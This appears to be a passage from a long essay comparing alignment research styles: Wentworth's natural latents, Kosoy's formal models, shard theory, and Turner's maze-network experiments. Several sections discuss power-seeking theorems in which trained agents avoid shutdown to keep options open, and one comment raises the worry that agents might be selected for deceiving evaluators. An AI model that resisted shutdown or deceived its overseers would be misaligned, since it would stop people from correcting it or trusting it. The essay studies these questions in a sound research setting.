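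Shimi encouraged philosophers and social scientists, who are less prone to that, to build more mathematical models. He also thought that most deconfusion needs only basic mathematics. He wrote that infra-Bayesianism might be an exception because Kosoy's applications might require more powerful tools, but he didn't know the theory well enough to rule out a simpler version.

### Whether precision slows research down

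The 2023 critics agreed that formalizing the wrong setting doesn't help much. They had advised people to work on open conceptual problems, such as finite systems, before formalizing further. But one of them, replying to Wentworth, thought more precision would help him reach useful true results faster, even if he didn't care about defensibility. The critic suspected that he associated precision too closely with working on the wrong questions. People can obsess over precision, but they can also think constantly about important problems and never produce a usable result. The critic allowed that different researchers may need different levels of precision, but guessed that Wentworth's style would work for very few people in the long run.

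One of their technical disagreements shows how much work an imprecise argument leaves to its readers. The critics objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. He answered that physics gives us strong reason to prefer one division, because influences in our universe are local. One critic tried to restate this as an argument and couldn't quite make it work. Physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to that centre, even though these variables depend on particles that are far apart. A series of small local changes to a description can also add up to a change that involves many variables. Wentworth may have had a narrower notion of a reasonable description in mind, but his sketch of the argument didn't specify one.

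The critic also thought most of the work would be turning Wentworth's ideas into substantial claims about finite systems, whereas Wentworth's posts gave the impression that much of the theory was already done. Wentworth conceded that the critic's instincts might be better than his own. The finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of those posts.

A coin with an unknown bias shows why the finite case is harder. Two people who could each toss it infinitely many times would both learn the bias exactly, so their summaries would be the same. If the coin is roughly fair and each person tosses it 1,000 times, their estimates will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 16 points for ten tosses each. A theory of finite systems has to specify how much two summaries can differ and still count as the same abstraction, and whether small errors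 stay small when an argument has many steps.

Both sides can cite the concession in their favor. The critics can argue that if Wentworth had tried to state precise finite theorems earlier, he would have found the difficulty sooner and described his progress more modestly. Wentworth can reply that fully proving the infinite versions would have been wasted effort, since the hard part was elsewhere. Both claims seem right, because one is about stating the finite theorems and the other is about proving the infinite ones.

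Wentworth had good reason not to polish theorems he expected to replace, but this didn't justify putting off writing down a crude finite claim, which might have shown him how hard the problem was. One of the critics later regretted not making it clearer that Wentworth's account of the programme was far more optimistic than their own.

### Natural latents

In 2023 and 2024 Wentworth worked mostly on natural latents, a mathematical version of natural abstractions. Take a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. In the simplest, exact case, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

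P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means once you know the summary, you learn nothing more about either part by looking at the other. The second, redundancy, means you can work out the summary from either part alone. The bias of a coin approximately meets both conditions for two long batches of tosses. You can estimate the bias fairly well from either batch, and if you already know the bias, you learn nothing about the second batch by looking at the first.

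Together, the conditions imply that different observers will agree. Suppose one observer's summary Λ satisfies mediation, and another observer's summary Λ′ can be worked out from either part. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the value of Λ′ worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity independent of itself can't vary, so Λ determines Λ′. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the observers have the same information even if they write it down differently.

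This comes close to Wentworth's standard for definitions, because two intuitive conditions determine the answer up to relabelling. He writes that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem. They are some evidence that his patience was worthwhile, but they identify which information matters without showing how a mind would represent it or what laws connect the high-level variables. The 2023 critics had raised the problem of representation, and Wentworth said then that he was working on it. It was still on his list of bottlenecks in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, where he describes the search for the next foothold as wide open.

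Some readers think that even this definition came too early. One commenter on the update objected that Wentworth generalizes from a few examples and lumps together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". The commenter also doubted that concepts like love and humour, which depend on how human minds work, would be natural for an AI. An earlier reader had asked how redundancy could account for the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, nobody can discover that there are three objects by examining only the rug. Either "three" is natural in some other sense, or one has to choose the parts of the system differently. This is a fair test by Wentworth's own standard, since he judges definitions by how well they match intuitive concepts.

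### Kosoy and Wentworth on the same problem

Kosoy and Wentworth do not seem to have argued directly about when to formalize, so the contrast between them comes from how they describe their own methods. They have worked on some of the same problems, including one that Wentworth called the pointers problem. People care about things in their own picture of the world that they never observe directly. An AI may have a different and better picture, so it is unclear how to transfer a person's goals to it.

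Kosoy reviewed the post and called the question important but not especially novel. She thought the post neglected how users' pictures of the world change as they learn, and she sketched a formal model in her review. It starts with a deliberately incomplete model of the world and a reward r for each of its states. Each more detailed hypothesis has a map ι from its states to those of the incomplete model, so a detailed state s earns the reward r(ι(s)). The agent can then learn which hypothesis is right without losing track of its goal. Kosoy acknowledged that this left many questions open, including what an agent is guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. Wentworth would first find out which concepts different minds share before writing down such a model.

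### When AI does the research

Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to AI if powerful systems arrive soon, but he thinks human understanding will remain the main bottleneck, because people will have to distinguish real progress from slop. He had argued this at more length in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about delegating alignment work to AI. Wentworth thinks most goods in his house have flaws he didn't know to look for when he bought them, and he expects alignment work outsourced to AI to go wrong in the same way.

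A commenter in the discussion applied this to proofs. Suppose an AI gives you a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for you, given your long-term values. You can't tell whether the proof is any good unless you understand your values well enough to judge its assumptions. Another reader replied that people can send back work they don't understand, so the dangerous errors are in work they wrongly believe they understand.

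AI that writes proofs also weakens one part of Wentworth's argument. If a machine can easily fill in the details of a sketch, a researcher loses little by trying several definitions, even if some turn out to be wrong.

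## Shard theory's case for working without a formal theory

Kosoy and Wentworth start by asking what an agent is in general. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who set out shard theory in 2022, started with people, because people certainly have human values, and asked how learning could have produced those values. They argued that trained neural networks probably acquire something like values in a similar way.

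A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that is active in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as its example. When a friend smiles, the smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a shard that favours spending time with the friend.

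Shards also come to influence plans. In Turner and Pope's original essay, a baby first learns a reflex to grab any juice in view. Later, when the baby can picture juice behind it, it turns around, grabs the juice and drinks, and the reward strengthens turning around too. When several shards are active, Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for and against plans. They estimated that most shards are only as goal-directed as a bacterium or a thermostat, though the bidding metaphor suggests little people in the head.

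Turner insists that shard theory rules some things out. In some well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner attributes their obedience to earlier rewards, which had strengthened their deference in similar situations. If ordinary people became especially obedient around chihuahuas, that would count against the theory. Most people would have guessed without a theory that chihuahuas don't have this effect, but Turner replies that somebody still has to explain the pattern.

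The prediction depends on the word "similar", which the theory doesn't define. It also doesn't define where one shard ends and another begins. One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes, and whether neurons can move between shards during training, and suspected that these questions couldn't be answered without a mathematical description. Intuition is good enough for lab coats and chihuahuas, but two people's intuitions could easily differ about an AI in a situation unlike anything in its training.

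### Copying a process without defining its result

Pope defended this way of working in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He gave the example of someone who wants to reproduce a painting but doesn't know which of its features matter. A photograph copies the colours better than a painter can but misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, while a painter gets all three partly right. Pope thinks that human values also have important features nobody has noticed, and that the safest course is therefore to copy the process that produces those values.

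The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera gives much finer control over what it copies. Pope answered that the analogy fails there because alignment has no tool equivalent to a camera. Deep learning works, while approximations to AIXI and other explicit designs hardly do anything yet.

This is a reasonable argument for copying something before you can define it, but you still have to know which parts of the process to copy. Pope thinks the important part is learning from prediction and reward, which brains and neural networks both do. If some inborn circuitry also matters, the copy will lack it, and the omission might be hard to notice without a definition of values.

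Pope also distrusts abstract reasoning about goals. He gives little weight to the orthogonality thesis because people arrived at it through introspection and ways of thinking that did not predict deep learning. Kosoy had settled her doubts about the thesis with mathematics, while Pope draws on experience with trained networks. Kosoy does not appear to have commented publicly on shard theory, and the demands for precision described below came from other people.

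### Training an AI to value diamonds

Turner once sketched how to train an AI that values diamonds. The AI would learn increasingly hard tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning chess games, and would be rewarded near a diamond each time it succeeded. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the AI would also acquire many other goals, such as being near diamonds or finding glittering things, and that nobody could tell which would survive once it reflected on them. Even if the plan partly worked, Soares wrote, people would not learn from it how to aim an idealized agent with unlimited computing power.

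Turner replied that training advice can be good even if nobody knows what the trained system will compute. "Use deep learning" is excellent advice for anyone who wants a computer to recognise images, although they won't learn from it how to write visual features by hand or what the network will do internally. He called unlimited computing power a red herring because it encourages people to imagine an AI that searches every possible plan for the best one, a design he thinks is basically impossible to align compared with an agent made of shards. AIXI, Kosoy's starting point, searches every possible plan in this way.

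The comparison with image recognition is weaker than it looks, because anyone can check an image classifier against labelled photographs. One commenter wanted to train huge numbers of diamond-seeking AIs with different settings and learn from the results, but worried that the agents that seemed better might only be better at deceiving people. Turner agreed that the outcome of reflection looks sensitive to details, and said it needed much more serious thought, for example "a mathematical theory of value coalitions". So he did want formalization for reflection, the stage hardest to observe in today's systems.

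Another critic asked how anyone could learn that ordinary training instils values reliably. Turner replied that this might be true, in which case the training would work whether or not anyone had good reason to expect it to. That is correct, but people deciding whether to run a powerful AI also need good reason to expect the training to have worked, and Kosoy wants a theory largely to provide it.

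### The argument over power-seeking

Turner had earlier done formal work himself. In 2021 he and others proved that, in environments the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids being switched off. A year later Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, noting that trained agents need not come close to maximizing reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, then examined how training affects power-seeking.

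Their argument starts from all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. It then reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and every state it can reach from there is also new. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, they can swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state r that the agent can revisit indefinitely. The altered function is still consistent with the agent's training behaviour, because neither state occurred in training. But the agent now does better by carrying on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly at r, whereas it could have collected it only once by shutting down.

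This works if the agent gives enough weight to future reward. With n such states to swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states, at least 90% do.

In the comments, Turner rejected the assumption that agents learn a random goal of this kind, writing that it is "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". His counterexample was a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Countless reward functions fit that training and assign arbitrary rewards to other places, including one that rewards only the bottom-left square. In new mazes, the network sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes for the cheese. A goal picked at random from these functions would hardly ever produce that behavior. Turner had expected roughly this result because of his informal view that networks develop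 motivations related to obvious correlates of past reward.

Krakovna replied that if you are informal, "it's hard to tell whether you are right". Turner had not defined "motivations", so she couldn't tell whether his claims conflicted with hers. She had already asked whether a shard was a policy, a utility function restricted to a context, or something else. As far as she could tell, it might be a subagent with its own utility function that is active only in some contexts. She argued that a formalism at least lets people see when it is wrong. She was asking for definitions and clearer claims, not hundreds of hours of theorem-proving, and she thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary of shard theory came from someone outside Turner's team.

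Turner answered that only his hypothesis was informal. He had made predictions about where the mouse would go, which people could grade. He agreed that shard theory needed more precision and said this was why he had started the maze project, which had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a shard-based agent.

The exchange is some evidence for Krakovna's view. Turner could point to the exact assumption he rejected because she and Kramar had written it down, while his own hypothesis gave her much less detail to respond to. The two sides then narrowed their disagreement. Krakovna accepted that the assumption doesn't predict how a network will generalize, and claimed only that it predicts a tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner said he still expects shard-based agents to seek power, but that the theorem gives no valid reason to think so.

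But the theorems also support Turner. He wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He had found no mistake in the proofs, but he had come to think that a reward function is a tool for adjusting a network during training and a poor description of the goals the network ends up with, so results about optimal policies made readers worse at reasoning about real systems. The 2022 paper had stated that trained agents need not be optimal, but this caveat evidently did little to keep Turner, its first author, from spending time he later regretted. Wentworth has a similar worry about theorems built on ad hoc definitions.

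The conclusion also depends on what the goals are about. Turner showed that if you assign a random utility to every complete history of actions and observations, the best policy looks like random twitching and has no tendency to seek power. A commenter objected that nobody would build an AI with such strange goals. The mathematics can't settle which kind of goal a trained network will have. Thorstad, writing from outside the field, examines this limitation in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asking how much we can learn from these theorems about the actual danger from AI.

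### The maze experiments

The first maze results appeared in March 2023 in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues), and a paper followed in October. The team studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block at the top right of the maze, but in the new tests it could be anywhere. The team focused on mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate.

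Standard reasoning about reward suggests that the mouse's behaviour should depend on how many steps away the cheese is. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing a prediction he had made using shard theory, that the straight-line distance would matter too, even when a wall made the walk long. The team found this effect.

The October paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), predicted the mouse's choice in about 5,000 mazes from three features: the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese, a reduction in errors of a little over a third.

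The team had expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the decision square was farther from the corner, but their first analysis showed the opposite. They later attributed this to a statistical artifact, because the sign of the effect changed depending on which other variables they included. A bigger problem was that in a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance to the cheese, the factor Turner had predicted, did not help predict the mouse's choice in some of the regressions. The paper reports mostly consistent findings across more than a dozen networks, so the effect is probably real, though less certain than one would assume from the headline accuracy.

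The team also looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They picked out 11 channels by eye that seemed to track the cheese. To check, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the mouse towards a chosen spot, although less reliably for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

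One reader asked why the team called a channel part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by motivation he meant any part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. That definition includes the belief. Anyone who distinguishes what an agent wants from what it believes would describe the same data differently, which is the problem Krakovna saw with the word.

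The results are strong evidence against the idea that the network learned one simple goal, such as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, but weaker evidence for shards. The team suggested that a single utility function might explain the behaviour. It would reward being near the corner, add a bonus for cheese and discount the future, and the agent would have to be unaware that reaching the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that this would work but thought it deserved a fair test. The network also has no memory, so experiments on it can't show what happens when an agent reflects on its own values, which was Soares's main concern.

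### Whether shard theory is a theory

In March 2024 Ngo, who had doubted in 2018 that intelligence has a simple theory, complained that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated a common view among machine learning researchers, that a network is a set of heuristics. He wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into agents that pursue goals, and thought shard theorists were too busy attacking the rational-maximizer view to provide one. Another commenter considered shard theory an improvement on both the heuristics view and the rational-maximizer view, but also thought it failed to explain how simple reflexes develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents.

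Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he had been working on pseudocode for how shards might plan. But he had burned out on explaining the basics, and he had come to think that further theory mattered less than finding out whether real networks have several context-dependent goals at all. He denied that he had only restated the common view. As he understood it, that view predicts a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics build up into intelligence during training.

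Turner has made a related claim more precise over time. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that trained agents will not, in general, aim at reward itself. The essay counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it would rather have the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza without the reward. In September 2023 he added that he was discussing only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it a separate model of the world to plan with. In a later defence of the essay, he distinguished valuing reward for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else, and said that a model's written reasoning isn't strictly enough to tell which it is doing.

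By 2025 some forum readers credited shard theory mainly with changing what safety researchers pay attention to. One thought its good parts amounted to explaining policy gradients to people who needed the explanation. Another replied that those people already understood the method but had neglected the idea that a careful choice of rewards could shape an AI's desires. Broad claims of novelty frustrated this second reader, who thought they hid the most interesting scientific question, which was how far a network's final values depend on the path its training takes. Researchers could study this by giving copies of a network the same tasks in different orders and comparing how the copies behave in new situations. They would first have to decide which differences in behaviour count as differences in values.
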